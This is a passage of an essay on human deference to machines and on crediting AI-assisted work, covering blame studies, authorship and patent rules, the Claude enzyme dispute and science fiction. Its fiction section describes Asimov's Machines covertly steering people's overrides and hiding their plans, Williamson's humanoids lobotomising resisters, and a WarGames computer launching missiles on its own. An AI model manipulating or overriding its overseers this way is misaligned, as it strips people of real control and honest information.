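When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame despite having had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator's blame protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over suddenly in the conditions Bainbridge had warned about.

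The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* only partly fits Elish's description of a crumple zone, because he could probably have prevented the grounding by acting on the lookouts' reports. The idea applies best to failures that an operator couldn't reasonably have noticed or stopped, so not every operator who gets blamed is a crumple zone.

Robin isn't a good test of the idea either, because Robin decided whether to publish. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020) is a better test. Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary accidents in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. This supports part of Elish's claim, since a human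 error seems to draw attention away from the machine's. But participants didn't simply blame the nearest human, and the drivers in these cases had made a real mistake.

Workers may lose credit for machine-assisted work while remaining responsible for checking it. An IT developer in India told a reporter, according to The Next Web, that "the praise goes to AI, but going through its content is our responsibility".

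### Does following the machine protect a professional?

A professional who worries about blame has to consider how people will judge each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is wrong, *F* the blame for following it wrongly and *O* the blame for overriding it wrongly. Overriding carries less expected blame if

*p* > *O*/(*O* + *F*).

If wrongly overriding a machine and wrongly deferring to it bring equal blame, a person who wants to minimize blame should override whenever she thinks the machine is more likely wrong than right. If a wrongful override brings twice as much blame, she should override only when she is more than two-thirds sure the machine is wrong. When both mistakes are equally harmful, that extra caution makes her decisions worse.

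Wrongly overriding a machine may well bring more blame in many institutions than following a wrong recommendation, because the record shows that the machine had the right answer and the person rejected it. Pretrial officers in Virginia had to explain overrides in writing, and Albright argues that a recommendation let Kentucky judges share the blame for lenient decisions. But neither case includes a measure of what happened to people who made mistakes.

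In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked American adults to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. When the AI recommended standard treatment, doctors who accepted its advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual treatment, rejecting its advice did not similarly reduce that risk.

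The freelancers on Upwork had the opposite incentive. They expected an evaluator to hold agreement with the AI against them, so they overrode it more. A hospital doctor may feel both pressures, since a court would look at one harmed patient, while her head of department sees how often she agrees with the program over a year. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on whether she expects to answer to the court or to her head of department.

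### Keeping better records

Much of the trouble arises when people disclose only that they used AI. Christoph Riedl, who co-wrote *The AI Penalty*, told a reporter that managers who get no details seem to assume the worker gave up control. A fuller record could correct that assumption, but it could also reveal more that people dislike, as the detailed notices did for news readers.

IBM based its AI Attribution Toolkit on the survey by He and colleagues. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* explains that users describe how much of the work they and the AI each did, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The toolkit then generates a short or long statement in a standard format. It relies on users to answer honestly, and they may often not do so. IBM's own developers were reluctant to tag code they had written with an AI assistant, and some said they would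 be embarrassed if colleagues knew. The Next Web reports that engineers at Adidas stopped using AI when the company made attribution mandatory.

In *CreditMap*, Bansal and Gangwani propose software that automatically logs a researcher's exchanges with a language model and assigns each contribution a role from a list that includes nine specific to AI. Each entry also carries a code calculated from the previous entry, so the codes no longer match if someone alters an old one. Of 250 questions about who had done what, 94% could be answered correctly from the full log, compared with 18% from CRediT, the list of contributor roles that many journals use, and none from a simple statement that AI was involved. The test is useful, but a yes-or-no statement could hardly have answered such questions.

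Bansal and Gangwani also report that 192 simulated reviewers, run on four language models, found the attribution much fairer with CreditMap. The effects on the reviewers' recommendations were smaller and have not yet been tested with people. The game-show experiment is a reason for caution about all of these results, because the language models in it judged contestants by how much they produced, while people cared about how hard contestants tried. A log of who produced what could therefore satisfy simulated reviewers but not human ones, who may also want to know about effort.

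The chain of codes protects only what is in the log. A researcher who doesn't want to share the credit can ask a chatbot on her phone and type in the answer herself.

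## How science, copyright and patent law assign credit

The IBM employees in He and colleagues' survey could divide credit with an AI however they liked, but scientific journals, copyright offices and patent offices need rules for assigning it. Nearly all of them recognise only people as authors or inventors. Journals want an author who can take responsibility for the work. American copyright law protects what a person has expressed, and patent law rewards whoever had the idea. A scientist can therefore be the author of an article without owning the copyright in its AI-generated illustration or being an inventor of the molecule it describes.

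### Why journals don't accept AI authors

After a few papers listed ChatGPT as an author, publishers and editors' organisations barred the practice in 2023. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, stated that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". It also said they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements, because they aren't legal entities. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors wrote that chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The *Nature* journals have a similar rule. *Science* at first banned AI-generated text, but later in 2023 began allowing it if authors disclose it.

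The ICMJE requires an author to contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the article, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. A language model can arguably meet the first two requirements. It can also produce a sentence approving the article, but it is hard to hold accountable because it has no job or reputation to lose if the data turn out to be false.

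Accountability doesn't fully explain who gets listed, though. Journals commonly list as authors researchers who died before publication, and a 2015 article on the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors, few of whom could have explained all of it. To meet the ICMJE's accountability requirement, an author only has to make sure that someone properly investigates any questions about the work. A person who used a chatbot can promise to do that, and journals hold that person responsible for whatever the chatbot wrote, including invented references.

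### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", and listed his AI system as its creator. According to PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026), the Office refused in 2019 and again in 2022 because the picture had no human author. A federal judge upheld the refusal in 2023, calling human authorship a "bedrock requirement of copyright", and an appeals court agreed in 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

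The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the appeals court looked at how the Act treats authors. Copyright normally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, for instance, and an author's spouse and children can inherit certain rights. These provisions make little sense for a machine.

The ruling is narrow. It doesn't settle, for example, whether someone who spends a day refining prompts is the author of the resulting image. By declining the case, the Supreme Court didn't endorse the lower court's decision. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) notes that people on both sides had asked the Court to clarify the status of works that are largely AI-generated. Thaler told lawyers writing for Mondaq that he had neither prompted the system nor edited the picture. In court he argued that he was the author because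 he had built and used the machine, but the appeals court wouldn't consider this because he hadn't made the argument to the Copyright Office.

### Prompts, selection and editing

In January 2025, the Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its study *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that, with current tools, prompts alone don't give a user enough control to make her the author. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the system determines how to express them. The Office gave the example of a long prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt left out details such as the cat's breed and pose, and the system added a human hand that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

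In the Office's view, revising a prompt doesn't strengthen a user's copyright claim, because it is only rolling the dice again. The Office has also refused to register images from the AI system Midjourney. Unlike Thaler, these applicants claimed to have created the images with AI assistance, according to Newsmax's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Dispute Over AI Material* (2026). One of them, Jason Allen, said he had entered at least 624 prompts and revisions for a single picture.

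A photographer chooses the position, the lens and the moment of exposure, and these choices determine much of what the picture shows. Artists can still object that photographers also leave a lot to chance. The difference in control is one of degree, and the Office accepted that tools offering more control could change its conclusion.

A user can still own what she contributes herself. If she gives the system her own drawing and it remains recognisable in the output, she has copyright in that part. She can also protect creative edits or a creative arrangement of several AI images, though choosing one output from many isn't enough. For the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Copyright Office protected the text and the arrangement but not the Midjourney images (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Someone could therefore copy one of the images, but not the whole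 comic.

A Chinese court took a more generous view of prompts. In 2023 a man surnamed Li sued a blogger for using, without permission, a picture of a young woman that Li had made with Stable Diffusion. The Beijing Internet Court decided that Li was the author because the way he chose the prompts and parameters, and adjusted both after seeing the first results, reflected his own aesthetic judgement. The blogger had to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

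The Beijing court agreed with the American courts that a machine can't be an author, but it required less control from the user. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to AI images of butterfly-shaped chairs, partly because the designer couldn't document how the images were made. A detailed history of prompts can therefore help a user win protection in China, but in the United States it may show that she has no claim to the image.

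### Who conceives an invention

In American patent law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic* describes conception as forming "a definite and complete idea" of the invention. A technician who builds a device to the inventor's instructions isn't an inventor, however difficult the work is.

Thaler also filed two patent applications that named an AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused both, and an appeals court upheld the refusals in *Thaler v. Vidal* in 2022. Mondaq's *The Final Word?* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear that case too. The question was simpler than in copyright, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The court did not decide how the law treats inventions that a person makes with an AI's help.

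In February 2024 the USPTO applied the Pannu factors, a test for joint inventors, to AI-assisted inventions. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI Assisted Inventions* (2025), each inventor must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, contribute something that isn't trivial compared with the whole, and do more than explain what is already known. The USPTO withdrew this guidance in November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Patent and Trademark Office released Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* explains that the factors apply to several people who may have invented something together, and an AI isn't a person. Someone who works only with an AI now has to meet the ordinary test of conception. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) quotes the USPTO's description of AI as "analogous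 to laboratory equipment".

Suppose a chemist asks an AI for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and it gives her a structure she had never thought of. Under the 2024 guidance, she could argue that the way she framed the problem was a significant contribution. She now has to show that she formed a complete idea of the molecule. If reading the structure on a screen counts as forming that idea, she gets all the credit for a molecule that the AI proposed. Otherwise, the molecule has no inventor and nobody can patent it.

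The new test looks harder for the chemist to meet, but IP Finance Blog's *USPTO Issues New Guidance on AI Assisted Inventions* predicts that it will make more AI-assisted inventions patentable. That seems plausible, because examiners generally presume that the people named on an application are the real inventors, and they no longer have to compare a person's contribution with the machine's. Drug companies also already patent molecules that automated screening picks from large collections. But people usually assemble those collections, while the chemist's AI came up with the structure itself.

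South Africa granted Thaler a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in 2021, without examining the question in depth. But Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that an American application can't name an AI as an inventor, even if it is based on an earlier foreign application that does.

### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. About 950 copies of Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours, looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the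 copies found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look. One copy found a string of repeated DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for an enzyme and an unknown protein. Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory experiments.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years and had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons". He said they had also used Claude for three years and given it unpublished findings and drafts of a manuscript and of his dissertation. The table sets out the two accounts as reported in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* and The Indian Express'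 *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

| Question | Anthropic | Mestre |
|---|---|---|
| Was the enzyme already known? | Yes, from earlier studies | Yes, he came across it in 2022 |
| Were the repeats and the second protein known? | It knows of no earlier publication describing the system | His group identified them over a year ago but hadn't published |
| Did his conversations with Claude play a part? | No, Claude wasn't trained on user transcripts and the biology team can't see them | Possibly, but he can't demonstrate it |
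| How much did people guide the search? | They gave broad directions | Probably more than the word "autonomous" suggests |

Both sides therefore agree that the enzyme itself wasn't new. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and Anthropic announced its results before any journal had reviewed them. There is good evidence that Mestre's group knew about the system first. Reporters saw his messages and research materials, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and others had discussed these systems with Mestre for years. There is no evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work, and Mestre himself thinks it more likely that prior knowledge and human direction guided the search than that his data reached the model.

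Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, which favours Anthropic. But in 2023 a biotechnology company filed a patent application that covers the enzymes Mestre found and lists him as a co-inventor. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, so this one was probably public well before the announcement. The Irish Times article doesn't mention whether the application also describes the repeats. If it does, Anthropic wasn't the first to disclose them, and Claude could have learned about them without access to anyone's private conversations.

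The other dispute is over how to divide the credit between Claude and Anthropic's scientists. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues' *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* credits the agents with the discovery in its title but lists six people and no AI as authors. Yoon and colleagues report that, according to the session transcripts, Claude found the system by examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. The transcripts support their account of the search but don't show what the model had learned beforehand. People had decided to look for reverse transcriptases and supplied five examples. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

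An outside reviewer could resolve much of this by reading the prompts and transcripts, and by searching the training data for Mestre's unpublished drafts. A nickname like "jumbotrons" should be easy to look for. Without such a search, a scientist who uses a model can't tell whether it learned an idea from someone else's draft, so she doesn't know whom to cite. Finkelstein thinks many scientists may now hesitate to give these tools unpublished results, and Mestre is moving his projects away from Claude.

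### Erdős problem 728

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. In fact it had found solutions in published papers. Bloom had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers. He objected to the announcement, and Weil deleted it. The search was useful, but the credit for the proofs belongs to the people who had published them.

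Problem 728, which an AI solved in January 2026, is a stronger case for crediting machines. The problem is whether *a* + *b* can exceed *n* by more than a given multiple of the logarithm of *n*, infinitely often, when *a*, *b* and *n* are whole numbers and *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!. Here *a*! means 1 × 2 × … × *a*. As worded, the question was too easy, because if *a* equals *n*, both expressions become *n*!*b*!, and the first divides the second however large *b* is. Erdős presumably meant *a* and *b* to be smaller than *n* by some fixed proportion, and the solution that mathematicians accepted is for that version.

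Several people and systems contributed:

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Working out what Erdős meant | People discussing the problem |
| Looking for an existing proof | People, who found related methods but no full solution |
| Producing the argument | GPT-5.2 Pro, operated by Kevin Barreto |
| Checking it | Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, which wrote the proof in the formal language Lean |
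| Explaining it | Nat Sothanaphan, who turned the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics |

Lean checks every step of a proof mechanically, so a reader doesn't have to trust Barreto or either AI system about the logic. This weakens the argument that a proof needs a human author to answer for it. But Lean would also have accepted a correct proof of the easy version, so someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended question. Someone also has to check that nobody has answered it before. Other mathematicians learn little from a formal proof until someone explains why it works, so Sothanaphan deserves credit for explaining this one, even though he didn't find the argument.

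### Do human-only rules reward the wrong people?

The main benefit of naming only people is that someone has to face the consequences. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge fined the lawyers who had submitted cases invented by ChatGPT. A fine would have achieved nothing if the brief had named ChatGPT as its author.

But the person who answers for the work may not have done it. Suppose an AI designs a study, analyses the data and writes the article, and a researcher only reads and approves it. She hasn't made a substantial contribution, which is the ICMJE's first requirement for authorship, and the AI can't be accountable for the work, which is the last, so strictly the article has no eligible author. Journals don't publish articles without authors, so she will probably name herself as the author and count the article towards her next promotion. American copyright law avoids crediting her for the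 AI's work by leaving the AI's part unprotected, so that anyone can use it. That seems fairer when the user did very little, but it gives the user a reason to conceal what the AI did.

Artists can lose copyright protection by being open about their use of AI. The Copyright Office registered the whole of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, then narrowed the registration after learning from the artist's social media posts about the use of Midjourney. Applicants must now disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim, unless the amount is trivial. Someone who doesn't disclose it may get the broader registration, although a court can disregard that registration if she knowingly gave false information. Inventors also have an incentive not to disclose AI use, because a chemist who admits that an AI proposed her molecule gives competitors an argument against her patent.

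Journals try to solve the problem by requiring authors to disclose their use of AI but not list it as an author. Readers then know what to check more carefully, and a person remains accountable. A disclosure as specific as the table for problem 728 can also show who did what more fairly than a list of authors does.

Disclosure depends on authors' honesty, and editors have no reliable way to detect AI-written text. The experiments on disclosure also found that people who admit to using AI risk losing trust and pay. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined about 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that explicitly disclosed AI use. Many of the other authors may have used no AI, or used it only for grammar, which some journals exempt, so this count doesn't show how many broke a rule. He and Bu also found signs that AI-assisted writing had grown rapidly, and by about as much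 in journals with AI policies as in those without.

Journals could ask every author, including those who used no AI, the same detailed questions, so that disclosing AI use would look routine. They could also publish the answers only after reviewers had judged the article, which would keep the answers from influencing the decision to accept it. Neither change would help an editor recognise a false answer.

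## How science fiction portrays people who defer to machines

Novelists and screenwriters described people who defer to machines long before psychologists ran experiments on such deference. An experiment usually follows people for an hour or a few months, while a story can follow a whole society until nobody remembers how people managed without the machines. The author has to invent the steps in that change, and readers can judge whether each one is plausible. A story still isn't evidence of how people behave, because the author decides what everyone does.

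### Forster's Machine

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people who live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. Everyone owns a Book that explains which button to press, and Vashti, a lecturer, kisses hers when she is alone. Forster wrote the story in response to one of H. G. Wells's utopian novels, according to Tearle's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster’s ‘The Machine Stops’*. He had complained in his diary in January 1908 that science was enslaving people instead of freeing them.

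Nobody in the story decides to hand over their judgement. People stop understanding the Machine as a whole because no one's job requires it. Its designers left full directions when they died, but each of their successors mastered only a portion of them. The better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose skills through lack of practice, but these workers lose their understanding even though they serve the Machine every day.

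The people in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" also give up their independent evidence. They abolish the respirators needed to visit the surface of the earth, reasoning that anyone curious about it can listen to a lecture. One popular lecturer tells his audience to learn about the French Revolution only through what he thinks someone thought someone else thought, and so on back to Mirabeau. He claims that each new intermediary improves the account, but each account depends on the one before, so a mistake near the beginning affects all the later ones.

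Then the Machine begins to fail. Gasping sounds spoil the symphonies, the bath water stinks, and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes. Vashti complains to a committee, which promises to fix the music but doesn't fix it. Eventually she hears the gasps as part of the melody. She changes her idea of the music to fit what she hears, whereas Collins's calculator users read 6.9999996 as 7 because they know what the answer should be. One of Vashti's friends hears a jarring noise and can't tell whether it comes from the wall or from inside her own head, so she has nothing left to check the Machine against.

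Vashti's son Kuno is the exception. HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (5)* reprints the scene in which he tells her that he reached the surface without a permit, by a way of his own. She whispers that this would be wrong. She has no legal objection to visiting the surface with a permit, but it shocks her that he worked out how to get there himself. Years later Kuno warns her that the Machine is stopping, and she laughs at him. The beds fail, then the air and the light, and both die in the collapse.

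Brian Aldiss, a novelist and historian of science fiction, called the story overpraised and disliked its moralising. Tearle thinks this is unfair and ranks it with *Brave New World* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He also writes that the Machine wants people to be weak and passive, but Forster's narrator doesn't mention such a plan. The narrator says that even the Central Committee only announced changes that people were already pressing for.

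The most convincing part of the story is that people gradually accept the defects, partly because this doesn't require a villain. The religion is less convincing as a prediction, since people can depend completely on an electricity grid without worshipping it.

### Williamson's humanoids

The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) work perfectly, unlike Forster's Machine, which harms people by breaking down. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids, discovers a new agency in his town run by small black humanoids whose directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They offer every household a free trial, after which people sign over their property in exchange for permanent service.

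At first the humanoids force nobody. Underhill's wife has just been wishing for a mechanical waiter that doesn't splash the soup, and other people want similar things. But their separate decisions soon leave Underhill no choice. One of his salesmen quits because his humanoid says he needn't work any more. A customer wants a refund on last week's android. His bank, impressed by the newcomers' deposit, refuses him another loan. When Underhill says he would rather run his own business, a humanoid tells him that human enterprise is no longer necessary. His refusal has little effect once everyone he deals with has accepted the humanoids, and an experiment in which one person accepts or overrides one piece of advice can't reproduce that pressure.

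The humanoids are also partly right. Underhill is so upset that he drives through a stop light into cross traffic. The humanoid that pulls him over explains that driving is too dangerous for people and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. What he has just done supports its argument. But the humanoids apply the same reasoning to everything else, until they have banned whatever is dangerous, exciting or new, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*. People who resist undergo brain surgery, which Tangent Online's *Dimension X* describes as a lobotomy. Underhill has seen what happens to people who are unhappy, so at the end he assures his humanoid that he is perfectly happy.

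The humanoids drive and cook better than people do, so deferring to them isn't overreliance in the usual sense. They follow their directive exactly, but the directive leaves out something people care about.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about this problem for years. In a 1960 article in *Science*, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", he argued that if we can't easily interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure we give it the purpose we really want. He often illustrated the danger with "The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 story by W. W. Jacobs in which a couple use a magic paw to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in an accident at work. The paw grants the wish as they worded it, and they hadn't thought to specify that their son should survive.

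Adding "and leave people free" to Williamson's directive would not easily correct it, because the humanoids would then need to know how many road deaths the freedom to drive is worth, and people don't agree on that. Wiener also worried that a machine could act so fast that people would notice the mistake too late. With the humanoids, people notice too late even without that speed, because they sign before they understand the directive.

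Stoddard, who wrote an appreciation of the story when it won a science fiction award in 2018, reads it as a comment on earlier stories about benevolent robots. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* draws a similar contrast between Asimov, who rejected the old plot in which artificial beings destroy their makers, and Williamson, who found a subtler threat in machines that are too eager to help.

Williamson followed the story with a novel, *The Humanoids*, which Kirkus considers more hopeful. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* says the novel's ending "decisively overturned" the moral of the first story. One reason to doubt this is that the novel's hero approves of the humanoids only after a machine has altered his mind. His approval is no better evidence that the humanoids are good for people than Underhill's claim to be happy.

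### The Machines that allow for disobedience

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) gave a more favourable picture of machines that know best. Four Machines direct the world economy and have ended war and famine. No one is forced to follow their directions, but people do because they think it wisest.

Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, wants someone to check the Machines, but no human can, because mathematicians developed them in ten steps, using each artificial brain to design a more complicated one. When Byerley's staff ask a Machine to explain the extra steel, it answers that the matter "admits of no explanation". He concludes that members of the Society for Humanity, powerful men who resent being told what to do, are ignoring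 the Machines' directions so that people will lose faith in them.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, replies that nobody can disobey the Machines in this way, because the Machines learn how each executive tends to depart from their instructions and allow for it. Suppose the Machine calculates that a factory should make 900 units, and the factory's manager always makes 10% fewer than it recommends. The Machine can recommend 1,000. The manager will think he has used his own judgement, and a record of overrides will show that he did, but the factory will still make 900 units.

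Calvin infers that the recent errors must be deliberate, since the Machines could have corrected for the Society's disobedience. She thinks the Machines let the Society's members fail to remove them from positions where they could threaten the Machines. One member loses his factory and gets another job, and a company loses control of its mercury mines.

Asimov's Machines can only cancel out an override that they can predict. If a manager cuts production because he has just heard that his largest customer is closing, the Machine couldn't have raised its recommendation in advance to compensate. In Asimov's example of such private information, an official tells Byerley that cotton buyers classify a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and listening to it crackle. The buyers can't explain how they do it, so nobody can give the Machine the data it would need to replace them.

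### Does Asimov approve of the Machines?

In 1980, the critic Patricia Warrick thought he broadly did. She read the story as suggesting that people have never been free, because they have always been at the mercy of the economy, the weather and war, and that control by machines is a better form of control.

*Isaac Asimov's Critique of Algorithmic Thinking* (Social Science Space, 2025), by the sociologist Robert Dingwall, argues that Asimov's technological admirers have misunderstood him. Dingwall thinks Asimov sets up worlds governed by rules to subvert the rules. His best example is the *Foundation* trilogy, where a mathematician's predictions of history fail when a mutant conqueror his model hadn't allowed for appears.

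Dingwall doesn't discuss "The Evitable Conflict", which fits his argument less well because the plan seems to be working. He dates Asimov's law that a robot may not harm humanity to a novel of the 1980s, although Calvin already states it for the Machines in this 1950 story. Calvin's version is an important step in the story because it lets a Machine harm a few people slightly for the good of everyone else, whereas the original First Law forbids a robot to harm any human being.

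The text supports both readings to some extent. Calvin has almost the last word, and when Byerley calls her explanation horrible, she answers that it may be wonderful. But she admits she is guessing, and earlier in the book she says that she likes robots considerably better than human beings. Her theory would also be very hard to disprove, because she treats the Machines' successes as proof of their competence and their failures as part of a plan they won't reveal. A reader who finds her reassuring has to trust her judgment. Byerley, who worries that humanity has lost its say, is probably a robot himself.

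Asimov's other work doesn't settle whether he endorsed rule by machines. He said in 1981 that his Three Laws were the only way for rational people to deal with robots, but added that people aren't always rational. In "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975), people feel like slaves of a computer that keeps them safe and comfortable, so they shut it down. Asimov apparently found rule by machines attractive and also understood why people would reject it. Even if he endorsed it, he assumed the machines would be competent and benevolent, and people who use real machines have to find out whether that is true of theirs.

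### One voter for the whole country

In Isaac Asimov's "Franchise" (1955), the computer Multivac predicts elections from early results. It needs fewer of them as it improves, until a single voter is enough. In 2008 it chooses Norman Muller, a shop clerk from Indiana. He answers questions, including one about the price of eggs, while instruments measure his body's reactions, and Multivac works out how the country would have voted. Muller never picks a candidate. He dreads the job beforehand but ends the day proud that, through him, the nation has exercised its right to vote.

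Each improvement saves money and, if the predictions are accurate, leaves the winner unchanged. But once people stop voting, nobody can check the predictions against how they would have voted, just as a court never learns what the defendants it detained would have done if released. The process still involves a person, Muller, but he has nothing to decide.

Real people had recently done the opposite. On election night in 1952, the television network CBS used a UNIVAC computer, which predicted a landslide for Eisenhower from a small share of the vote. Opinion polls had suggested a close race, so the people running the computer didn't believe the forecast and held it back, but Eisenhower did win by a landslide.

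### When nobody believes the output

Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965) consists entirely of letters and official notices. A man returns an unwanted copy of Robert Louis Stevenson's *Kidnapped* to his book club, and the club's computer bills him again. The debt goes to a collection agency and then to court, where someone miscodes a record card and turns the case into a criminal one. According to the records, the man has now kidnapped Robert Louis Stevenson, and because Stevenson is listed as dead, the charge becomes murder. Officials eventually realise that he is innocent and issue a pardon, but another coding error delays it, and it arrives too late to save him.

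Unlike Forster's characters, who revere the Machine, Dickson's can act on the computer's record without believing it. Some of them can see that the charge is absurd, but each has authority over only one step, so warning people about automation bias wouldn't have saved the man.

ICT in Education's *Dystopian visions* says the point of Dickson's story is that you can't argue with a computer, but its examples show that staff can sometimes work around one. When a booking system didn't let the reviewer pay for a course with credit, a senior administrator changed the price of the course. A cashier who couldn't scan an item scanned a different product and altered the price. These workarounds are useful, but they create false records, and the customer in Dickson's story is condemned because of false records.

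### The officer who won't turn his key

At the start of the film *WarGames* (1983), two American officers in an underground missile base receive a launch order with valid codes. Both have to turn a key. The senior officer wants to speak to a person by telephone first, can't reach anyone, and refuses to turn his key even when his colleague points a gun at him. The order turns out to be a test, which 22% of the commanders failed. Officials respond by replacing the crews with a computer.

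The test shows that some officers won't launch, but not whether each officer doubted that the order was genuine or believed it and was unwilling to kill millions of people. The air force could have addressed doubts by giving officers a way to confirm an order. Replacing the officers removes both kinds of refusal, including refusals that would stop a war from starting by mistake.

Later, a teenager breaks into the computer and starts what he thinks is a game. Its simulated Soviet attack appears on the military's screens, and a general prepares to retaliate. The scientist who created the program persuades him to wait. When headquarters calls the bases that should have been destroyed, people there answer. The calls are a good check because they don't depend on the screens. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have made a similar check with their second positioning system, but they didn't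 use it.

In September 1983, a few months after the film came out, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of five American missiles. He reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. He was right, though he couldn't be sure at the time.

*WarGames* begins by showing why people should stay involved, but the 
machine makes the last good decision. The computer tries to launch the missiles by itself and stops only after simulating every possible war and finding that nobody wins. Wiener had been less optimistic in his 1960 article, where he warned that a machine trained on war games might win on points and destroy the country if the rules for winning didn't match what the country wanted. The computer in *WarGames* avoids this only because its rules don't count mutual destruction as a victory.

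### Poems and novels under someone else's name

The narrator of Kurt Vonnegut's "EPICAC" (1950) is a mathematician who wants to marry his colleague Pat. He asks EPICAC, the giant computer they work with, for help, and it writes her a long love poem. He signs it, and she is delighted. She later agrees to marry him if he writes her a poem every anniversary. But EPICAC has fallen in love with her too. When the narrator explains that a woman can't marry a machine, it destroys itself overnight, leaving him 500 anniversary poems as a wedding present.

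The narrator tells the reader that EPICAC wrote the poems, but he doesn't tell Pat. Telling her would do much more than slightly lower her estimate of his share of the authorship, because she takes the poems as evidence of what he feels and who he is. A market report, by contrast, is equally useful to a client whoever wrote it. Unlike real chatbots, EPICAC also has feelings, so the narrator wrongs it as well as deceiving Pat.

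Roald Dahl's "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953) is about money. Adolph Knipe, an engineer whose stories no magazine will buy, builds a machine that writes fiction. The operator selects the type of story and, for novels, uses pedals to control ingredients such as passion. Knipe then offers successful authors a lifelong income if they stop writing and let him publish the machine's work under their names. Many sign, and within a year the machine is producing at least half of all fiction published in English. The narrator, who has a contract on his desk and hungry children in the next room, prays for the strength to refuse.

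Knipe pays to use authors' names because readers choose books by author. In the experiments on AI and pay, people paid workers less for using AI, so Knipe would have good reason to keep the machine secret. His authors don't defer to the machine's judgement and may well think its novels are bad. They sell him their reputations, which readers continue to trust when judging books.

In Fritz Leiber's *The Silver Eggheads* (1962), which the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* describes as a gentle satire, authors are figureheads who operate "wordmills". They revolt and destroy the machines, but unlike Dahl's authors, who could write before they signed their contracts, they find writing by themselves harder than they had expected.

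### Do stories change what people think of machines?

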